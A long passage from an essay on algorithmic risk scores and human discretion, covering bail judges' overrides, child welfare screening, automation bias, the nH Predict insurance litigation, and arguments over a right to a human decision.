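Researchers comparing judges with an algorithm can't simply leave out the jailed defendants, whose outcomes are missing. Judges see things that aren't in the data, and if they jail the people who strike them as dangerous, the released defendants with a given risk score will be safer than the jailed defendants with the same score. Guessing the missing outcomes doesn't work either, because the result depends too much on the guess. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested the two extreme guesses on bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city.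 It found that 98% of the judges did worse than the city's algorithm if every jailed defendant would have behaved perfectly, and that none did if every one of them would have offended.

Their own method, in a paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025, narrows this down a great deal. They begin by holding the release rate fixed. A judge who jails half of all defendants will probably see less trouble from the rest than a colleague who jails one in ten, even if she has no talent for spotting risk. So they compare each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, lowest scores first. Let *J* be the misconduct rate among the people a judge releases, where misconduct means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. Let *A* be the rate among the people the algorithm would release at the same share. The effect of her discretion is

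*J* − *A*.

The difference is zero if she ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm, even if she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, and positive if her ranking is worse than the algorithm's.

The researchers can calculate *J* directly from the records, but *A* is harder to find because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed. The judges work in rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time are assigned to judges nearly at random. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants. To find *A*, the researchers take everyone whose score is in the lowest 80% and compare how all the judges' decisions turned out for that group. Say that judges who released 80% of the group saw misconduct from 12% of those released, and judges who released 90% saw it from 13%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes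 would be missing, so *A* is about 14%. If the misconduct rate among the defendants the first judge released is 16%, her overrides have raised it by two percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues repeat this for other score cutoffs to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. They then adjust for chance, since some judges heard only about a hundred cases.

The method's weak point is that it extends a straight line beyond the observed data. In this city the extension is usually short, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Other approaches give less certain results. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only partial answers where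 the judge sees more than the records contain, and reaching a single figure requires further assumptions.

### Sixty-two bail judges

The study covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. (The figures can't show how often a judge disagreed but went along, perhaps because a recommendation changes what a decision costs her, as Albright suggests in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.)

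Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by picking defendants at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

Simple arithmetic supports the comparison with chance. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The straight-line estimate for all defendants, jailed and released together, is 14.7%. Both figures can be true only if about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The judges seem to have jailed people who were safer, on average, than those they released.

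This part of the result is less certain than the rest. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, which grows to about six points when it all falls on the jailed minority. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share might be under half. The 90% share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is much more certain, with a standard error of six points. It barely changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only violent ones, and it rose to 95% against a more sophisticated algorithm.

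The judges also had little chance to learn anything useful. They generally decided from the written report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked no questions. The judges mostly didn't make inquiries like an officer's call to a hospital, so the study is better evidence about overrides based on a file than about overrides that follow an inquiry.

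### What the better judges did

Ten percent of the 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates are too imprecise to identify them reliably. That would be a problem for a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm. To study what good judges do, Angelova and colleagues used a looser test, counting a judge as better unless she was at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm. The differences in skill seem to have been real, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

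Experience, sex, race, party and having a law degree didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and the people whose cases they overrode were similar on the facts the algorithm used.

The researchers then repeated Goldberg's clinician experiment with the judges, training a model on those same facts to imitate each group. The weaker judges did worse than the model that imitated them, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had. The better judges outperformed their model, so they were probably using information that wasn't in the algorithm's data.

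The weaker judges also used outside information, but they used it badly. They were less willing than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well, and more willing to release people with aggravating factors in the report, which did predict it. When an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

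The better judges also set money bail less often and ordered drug treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim more often, which complicates the result. The study counts defendants who couldn't pay bail as jailed, so a judge who sets bail without asking what a defendant can afford may be sorting people by wealth without meaning to. And if treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of the better judges' success came from helping the people they released, which deserves credit but is a different skill from predicting whom to release.

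To assess fairness, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes the evidence about what the better judges knew as suggestive because the sample is small.

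### When people know something the score leaves out

The bail result fits a wider pattern. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but just under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. The combination tended to do worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was the better of the two, and to beat both when people were better.

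Most of those experiments used systems that are now old, but an early trial with a large language model had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them consult GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Stronger models will make it harder for people to improve on a recommendation by overriding it, at least when they have only the same written file as the model.

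Child protection is a better test of what people can add. When someone reports a family to the child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker decides whether to investigate, with the help of a risk score based on past records. A study of decisions from 2016 to 2018 reported that if the agency had followed the score alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. When workers made the decisions with the score, the gap was 9 points. After the county sent the researchers corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) put the gap at 17.9 points for the score alone and 7.1 for the workers.

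That finding held after the correction, but the accuracy comparison reversed. In the old data, the score alone was right 51.0% of the time and the workers 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

The smaller gap isn't enough to show that the workers were right. In the corrected data the gap before the county introduced the tool was 7.8 points, so the workers may have carried on much as before. If the score was correct about which children were in danger, ignoring it left some of them there. If the score had picked up old prejudices from the agency's files, ignoring it was sensible. Nor does discretion always narrow such gaps. In Kentucky, judges overrode a lenient default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to earlier work by Albright that Lee, Alvero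 and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

Another Allegheny study gives better evidence of the workers' skill. A glitch had made the tool show some wrong scores, and Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. Something else the workers knew about the family must have made them doubt the score.

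The strongest evidence comes from a later trial in a large Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned whether the teams screening reports could see a family's risk score. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The score went from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud, so the designers had in effect left workers to weigh that information themselves. A child with no history could score very low even if the caller described clear sexual abuse, which the agency had to investigate by law.

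Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. Hospital records avoid much of the selection problem because they exist whether or not anyone investigated the family.

The teams got these results by choosing better whom to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the children with high scores, but the children they left alone came to less harm afterwards. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history and left them more attention for the new report.

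They also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the county couldn't legally let the score decide, so the trial had no group of families whose cases were decided by the score alone.

A team can have a good reason to pass over a high score even if the score is accurate. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of serious harm, but another visit would lower it only to 38%. A second child has a 15% risk that a visit would lower to 5%. Visiting the second child prevents five times as much harm, but it looks like a mistake when judged against the tool's prediction. Grimon and Mills suspect that the workers were making judgments like this.

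### Two scores for one applicant

University admissions officers pursue several aims at once, and nobody can check afterwards whether they admitted the right class. Lee and colleagues therefore asked the narrower question of whether the officers' decisions depended on which model the university happened to use.

The researchers worked with a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle and built two models to predict whether it would admit an applicant. The models used the same method and the same facts, but one learned from a single year of past decisions and the other from two. They were about equally accurate, yet they gave different scores out of ten to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The same predictive multiplicity would have decided Omar's claim, but here people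 saw the score and then made the decision.

The choice of model made little difference. Where the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a gap that chance could easily produce. The effect also did not grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart.

Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. That is about a quarter of the admission rate for these applicants, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also can't tell whether the officers gave the score weight but discounted small differences, or mostly ignored it. The university presented the score as a rough signal for allocating attention, and officers might rely more on an explicit recommendation. The experiment is decent evidence that experienced readers can protect applicants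 from a model's quirks, though it did not test whether applicants are protected from the readers' own quirks.

### Right about what?

The bail study can evaluate overrides because the law there gives judges a single aim. Judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that in sentencing and college admissions, decision-makers may pursue several aims, and an algorithm often predicts only some of them.

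Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores for people convicted of felonies. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. If sentences should depend only on the risk of reoffending, those overrides were errors. If sentences should also reflect how much a person deserves blame, and the young deserve less, many of the overrides may have been correct, though records of later arrests can't settle whether they were.

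Stapleton and colleagues make a similar complaint about Allegheny County. The workers there didn't accept the tool's outcomes as the measure of their job, so scoring them on those outcomes means judging them by goals they weren't pursuing.

Something like mercy is unlikely to explain all of the bail results. Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 81 people. One is a man with a 40% risk of misconduct, whom she releases because his daughter is about to have an operation. The algorithm would have released someone with a 20% risk in his place. Her choice adds 0.2 expected cases of misconduct among the 81 people, or about a quarter of a percentage point. To reach the average gap of 2.4 points through mercy alone, she would have to do this about ten times in every 100 cases, which is more than half of all the overrides in the study. Mercy also can't explain why judges jailed people in 12%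 of the cases where the algorithm recommended release. Most judges did worse than the algorithm within every group the researchers checked, whether they divided defendants by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge.

So mercy probably explains a small part of the gap at most. Bail law in that city also doesn't allow it, so a judge who released people out of pity would be failing at her legal task, though not at prediction. The study is strong evidence against letting most judges override a bail recommendation because they feel they know who will come back to court, but much weaker evidence about offices where the law requires more than a prediction.

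Leila's agency is one of those offices. Some of its overrides are about facts, such as whether she was really in hospital, and the agency could count how often its officers get those right. It could avoid the selection problem by fully checking a random sample of the claims it would otherwise refuse. But nothing that happens to Leila afterwards will show whether Anna or Dora was right about her thirteen days at home.

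## Does a human in the loop keep real discretion?

Anna and Dora could disagree about Leila's thirteen days at home because each of them actually made a decision. Suppose the agency installs software that recommends accepting or refusing every late claim, and keeps both officers to approve the letters. Formally, they have as much discretion as before, but how much they have in practice depends on whether they can still notice reasons to depart from a recommendation and realistically act on them.

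### Forty-one policies

Governments often point to a human in the loop to reassure people about software. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents, mostly laws, bills and official guidance, that prescribe a role for people in automated government decisions. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep the discretion to depart from a system's output. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", which broadly means the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information herself.

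Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Giving that person real authority is of limited help, because people are bad at telling a system's good outputs from its bad ones. Police officers in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green thinks the conditions for meaningful review don't solve this problem either. Judges can already overrule risk scores and often do it badly, and explanations sometimes make people trust an output more even when it is wrong.

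Green adds that a safeguard that doesn't work can do harm by making a bad system look safe. His main example is *State v Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS scores but let judges use them in sentencing, provided the judges exercised their own discretion and saw a written list of the tool's problems. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to show it to judges, and if it does change some, the court's worries apply to those sentences.

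The court has a partial answer. A score can tip a close case without deciding it alone, and appeal courts routinely ask whether a disputed piece of evidence made any difference. But Green's practical objection still holds. If the court wouldn't have trusted COMPAS by itself, it needed evidence that judges catch the tool's mistakes, and there was very little.

His evidence covers two opposite failures, though. The London officers deferred too much. The American judges he cites often overrode recommendations to release people, and the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. A government that wants someone to correct errors should worry about both failures. But a judge who overrides half of the recommendations still has discretion, even if she uses it badly, whereas an officer who never overrides any may have lost it. This can happen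 in several ways while the officer keeps her job.

### Agreeing without looking

People who oversee automated systems can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other available evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer aid that was usually reliable. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid noticed 97% of those events. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid when their gauges contradicted it.

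Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and asked them to classify the images. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

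People may defer to advice whether it comes from a person or from software. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and took place soon after the childcare benefits affair, which may have made them more wary. The results suggest that Anna might defer to a confident colleague as readily as to software. Software could still have a larger effect, because every officer in the agency would get advice from the same system all day.

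A reviewer can also stop paying attention because the system is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters algorithms of different quality to help them assess job applications. The recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each application and judged less accurately than those with the worse one. Paying less attention makes sense to a busy recruiter, since checking a system that is nearly always right is mostly wasted effort, but the rare errors then get through.

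A reviewer who relies on an AI system for long enough may lose the skill she needs to catch its errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious growths. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% for patients they examined without the system. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the later patients may have been healthier, and three months is a short time to forget a skill. Still, a fall of about a fifth is a warning for any office that expects its staff to take over when the software fails.

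Green connects this with the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the machine. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This argument is strong when officers have only the same information as the software. It is weaker when they have other information, as child protection workers in Allegheny County apparently did when they distrusted scores that a glitch had corrupted.

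Finding out something else takes time. Suppose Anna has 90 files to approve in a seven-hour day. If she spends two minutes on each, she has four hours left, enough for 16 fifteen-minute phone calls. If she spends four minutes on each so that she can read the letters, she has one hour left, enough for four calls. The agency has not told her to follow the software, but her workload leaves her little time to do otherwise.

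*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the ProPublica reporters Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, describes a system at the American insurer Cigna that picked out claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months they refused more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time for a doctor to exercise medical judgment. Cigna replied, perhaps correctly, that the process didn't deny anyone treatment because it concerned payment for care that patients had already received.

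### Somebody else to blame

Even if Anna finds the time to read the hospital letter and concludes that the software is wrong, she still has to override it under her own name. Albright measured how much this can matter by studying a change in Kentucky's bail policy. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new facts about any defendant.

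Lenient decisions nevertheless rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Some of that rise might have occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which a few had presumably been ignoring. To estimate how often they ignored it, Albright compared decisions made before the policy for people just above and just below the boundary between low and moderate risk. These decisions would have been similar if no judge had used the levels, but the gap between them suggested that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants close to the boundary between moderate and high risk.

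Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a judge releases a man who then commits a crime, some of the blame now goes to whoever designed the recommendation. The pattern fits this explanation better than the idea that judges learned something about risk, but it isn't direct evidence of what any judge feared.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of the same pressure. They treat the recommendation as a default and assume that a mistake costs the decision-maker more if she made it by departing from the default. Their model fits easily onto Leila's agency, where the threshold for refusing a claim was *b* / (*a* + *b*), with *a* the harm of wrongly paying and *b* the harm of wrongly refusing. Now let *d* be the extra trouble an officer gets into if she pays a claim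 against the software's advice and it turns out to be invalid. She will refuse whenever the chance that the claim is invalid is greater than

*b* / (*a* + *b* + *d*).

Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the threshold should be 0.5. The software recommends refusing Leila's claim. After reading the hospital letter, Anna puts the chance that the claim is invalid at 0.3, so she should pay it. But a wrong override would mean an audit and a poor appraisal for her, and *d* is 2. This lowers her threshold to 0.25, and she refuses the claim. The agency's records will show only that she agreed with the software, even though she read the file and disagreed with it.

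McLaughlin and Spiess include a matching penalty for an officer who refuses a claim that the software would have paid. That penalty is probably smaller in real offices. An auditor may discover that an officer wrongly paid a claim, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may just give up. So a recommendation probably influences officers most when it is the harsher option.

The Kentucky recommendation was the more lenient option, so its effect on the judges' discretion is harder to determine. Some judges may have already wanted to release people but held back because they feared bad press. If so, the recommendation removed one improper influence on their decisions while adding another, and it may have left a few judges freer to act on their own view of the case. Albright's figures don't separate these judges from the ones who followed the recommendation because it was easier.

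One remedy in the model is for the software to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. An officer with no default to depart from can use everything she knows without risking the extra penalty. She loses the information a recommendation would have given her, but in borderline cases that is often little. McLaughlin and Spiess derive this from theory and didn't test it on officials.

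### 16.6 days

Managers can also deliberately make it harder to disagree with a system. The best-documented accusation of this kind concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing her with six million earlier patients. Ross and Herman (2023) describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, in their reporting for the health news site STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prize page *Finalist*. In 2019 the program predicted that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and couldn't dress, go to the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of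 care.

A doctor was in the loop, a medical director at NaviHealth, which ran the program for her insurer. Two days before the refusal, the director had cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she no longer qualified.

Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020, and most of what Ross and Herman report about NaviHealth's staff comes from the following years. Case managers gathered a patient's records, ran the program, and either asked for more days or recommended a refusal. A NaviHealth physician then made the final decision. For 2022, internal documents set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the program projected. For 2023, the target was under 1%.

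The target applied to each case manager's patients as a group, so no patient had to leave on exactly the predicted day, but it still left very little room. One case manager had 27 patients on an ordinary day and 40 in a bad week. If the program predicted 17 days for each of 27 patients, the total would be 459 days, and 1% of that is about four and a half days. An extra week for one patient would break the target unless another patient left early.

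Former case managers told Ross and Herman that managers questioned requests for longer stays and that people could lose their jobs for missing the target. NaviHealth fired one of them, Amber Lynch, who said the reasons included her length-of-stay figures and late paperwork. A training document advised that when a nursing home said a patient wasn't safe to leave, staff should explain that the projection came from similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" That question is fair if the person asking it is willing to consider the answer. But when staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor conceded that the physician wasn't necessarily reading everything they wrote.

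UnitedHealth rejects this account. It told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and denied using nH Predict to make them. It told STAT that medical directors make every adverse decision, that the 1% figure was one of several measures, and that managers didn't apply it to individual patients. Ross and Herman relied on internal documents and a handful of former employees, who may not be typical. Several of them found the program useful and objected only to how managers used it.

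The company's defence is that physicians decide. *Strange Loops* (2019), by Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, distinguishes between whether a person actually controls a decision and whether a person appears to. A service that looks automatic may depend on workers behind the scenes, and a decision that seems to come from a person may come from a machine. The paper calls the second arrangement "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older object, like the shutter sound on a phone's camera. False appearances matter even when the decision is right. A patient who thinks a doctor weighed her case may see no point in disputing an estimate she has never heard of, and voters can't judge how much automation they want if they don't know how much they have.

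Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company deliberately used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and disciplined and dismissed those who deviated. The judge found that federal law barred several of their claims but let the contract claims continue, because plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends largely on whether doctors were actually involved in the decisions or only appeared to be.

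The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) dealt with which documents UnitedHealth has to hand over. UnitedHealth objected that some of the questions rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict determines coverage, a dispute the court left for later. The court ordered the company to produce documents on whether anyone designed the program to supplant physicians' decisions. It also ordered documents on how the company evaluates, pays and disciplines the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. It did not order the company to disclose the source code. That seems the right choice for finding out whether these employees have real discretion, because the personnel records could show what happened to those who thought a figure like 16.6 was wrong, while the code might show how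 the program arrives at it.

The order also mentions a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could mean that doctors were deferring to the program, or that the company had adopted a stricter policy and the doctors were applying it themselves. In August 2026 the lawyers were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

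### The crumple zone

When a decision like Walter's goes wrong, somebody has to answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the technological system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

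Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers for investigating badly. The police chief also blamed them, saying on television that the technology hadn't failed and that the detective and his commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. He and the companies had far more influence than the detective over whether Detroit used it.

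The officers had done a poor job, and Elish's idea doesn't excuse them. It concerns how much of the blame falls on people who had little control over the system. A human in the loop can be useful to an organisation because she can take some of the blame, even if she never changes a decision.

This seems to conflict with Albright's theory, in which following a recommendation protects the judge. The difference may come from what the organisation has told people to do. Kentucky's policy recommended release, so a judge who released somebody was following it. Detroit could claim that a match was only a lead, which made the officers responsible for checking it. Leila's agency could benefit from both approaches. If its managers question every override but it states in its letters that an officer has considered the claim individually, Anna takes a risk whether or not she agrees with the software.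 Her safest course is to agree and then write a note that makes it look as if she had checked.

### Other jobs for a person

Green mostly asks whether people improve decisions. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one of the jobs a person in the loop may have. The person may also be there to take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, treat the claimant with dignity, be accountable for the decision, help people use the system, or slow it down. They argue that lawmakers go wrong when they add a human without deciding which of these jobs they want done, as if any person would do them all.

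The jobs have different requirements. Explaining a refusal kindly to Leila takes patience and a private room, but not the power to reverse it. To catch errors, a person needs evidence that the software lacks, time to look at it, and authority. The jobs can also conflict. An officer who knows she is there to take the blame will be less inclined to make the unusual decisions that correcting errors sometimes requires.

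So evidence that reviewers miss errors doesn't show that an agency should remove the reviewers. But this defence supports keeping a human in the loop more than it supports discretion, because several of the jobs on the list don't require discretion. Someone without discretion also may not be able to do the job of giving reasons. If Anna approved a refusal because she had two minutes and a target, any reasons she writes afterwards are not the reasons for the decision. A similar doubt applies to dignity. Leila may feel better treated after talking to a sympathetic officer who can't change anything, or she may feel insulted once she learns that the officer had no power to help.

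### What helps

Green accepts that better training and design might improve oversight, though he doubts that they can fix it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automatic system for diagnosing faults. Those who saw the system make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. An agency could easily do something similar by including a few wrong recommendations in its training files.

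General instruction about AI seems to offer less protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of them received advice from a language model that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received advice without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

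Changes to the order and pace of the work have had better results. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several ways of presenting AI suggestions to 199 people who were replacing ingredients in meals. People followed wrong suggestions less often when they had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it than when they were simply shown it with an explanation. They also liked those arrangements least. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject a wrong suggestion with 25 seconds to consider it than with ten. Both studies used short tasks with little at stake, so the results may not hold for a caseworker in her third year on the job.

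The Colorado child protection trial is better evidence, because real children came to less harm when the teams could see a risk score. Those teams had also just heard a new allegation, so they had independent information to weigh against the score. Anna has no such information if all she gets is the same screen and two minutes. Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms was a reasonable summary of the research in 2022, but it is too strong if applied to every way of organising the work.

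The training and interface experiments didn't change the consequences of disagreeing. A participant who rejected a suggestion about ingredients didn't have to explain her decision to a supervisor or worry about her job. If NaviHealth's case managers had first written down their own estimate for each patient, they might well have noticed more people who needed another week. But with 27 patients and the 1% target, they would have had only about four and a half extra days to divide among them.

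## Is there a right to a human decision?

UnitedHealth tells its critics that physicians decide how long it covers a patient's nursing-home care. This defense assumes that patients are owed a physician's decision, and that a program deciding alone would wrong them even if it made fewer mistakes. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq looked for a justification for such a right and concluded that there is no general one.

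Huq considers only state decisions about people's benefits or liberty. He points out that a right to some human involvement would be trivial to satisfy, since people design every predictive model. To be meaningful, the right has to guarantee human judgment after the software has classified a particular person.

His hardest case comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Taylor seems to have a right to a human decision if anyone does.

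### Huq's four grounds

Huq first considers whether accuracy could justify a right to a human decision. American courts guarantee a process with an acceptable overall error rate, not a correct decision in every case, and even criminal trials convict some innocent people. A claimant could therefore demand a human on grounds of accuracy only if humans made fewer errors, and the evidence mostly suggests that they make more when predicting. Huq takes seriously the concern that a model's errors may fall more heavily on one race, but human errors can be just as unevenly spread and are usually more frequent.

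Huq next considers the interests of the person concerned, who may want to take part in the decision even if it makes no difference to the result. He doubts that she loses much when software decides. A defendant in a busy criminal court may find the procedure as baffling as any algorithm. Facing an official can also be humiliating, since a powerful stranger goes through her failings and may dislike her. Huq mentions users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Leila might well prefer typing two dates into a website to explaining her illness to Bram. This is a good reason not to force a human decision on anyone, but it is a weaker objection to a right to one, which Leila could decline to use.

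Besides wanting to take part, Taylor had information that would have changed the result, and Huq accepts that this is the most appealing argument for the right. He replies that an agency has to consider everyone who would use the right, including undeserving claimants, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. People with money or education are more likely to appeal, whether or not their claims have merit, and the reviewer can't easily tell an honest appeal from a false one.

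Allowing appeals to a human reviewer could increase the total number of errors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them by mistake. If half of the wrongly refused claimants and a fifth of the others appeal, the reviewer gets 50 good appeals and 180 bad ones. If she accepts 80% of the good appeals and 20% of the bad ones, she corrects 40 mistakes and makes 36 new ones. If she instead accepts 25% of the bad appeals, she makes 45 new mistakes, and the total rises from 100 to 105.

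That conclusion depends on treating all errors as equally bad. If refusing a valid claim is three times as bad as paying an invalid one, the 100 original wrong refusals do 300 units of harm. The less careful reviewer leaves 60 wrong refusals and 45 wrong payments, which together do 225 units. Her decisions on appeal raise the number of errors from 100 to 105 but reduce the harm by a quarter. Huq is right that wrong payments do harm, since the money could have gone to somebody in need, but he doesn't show that they do as much harm as wrong refusals.

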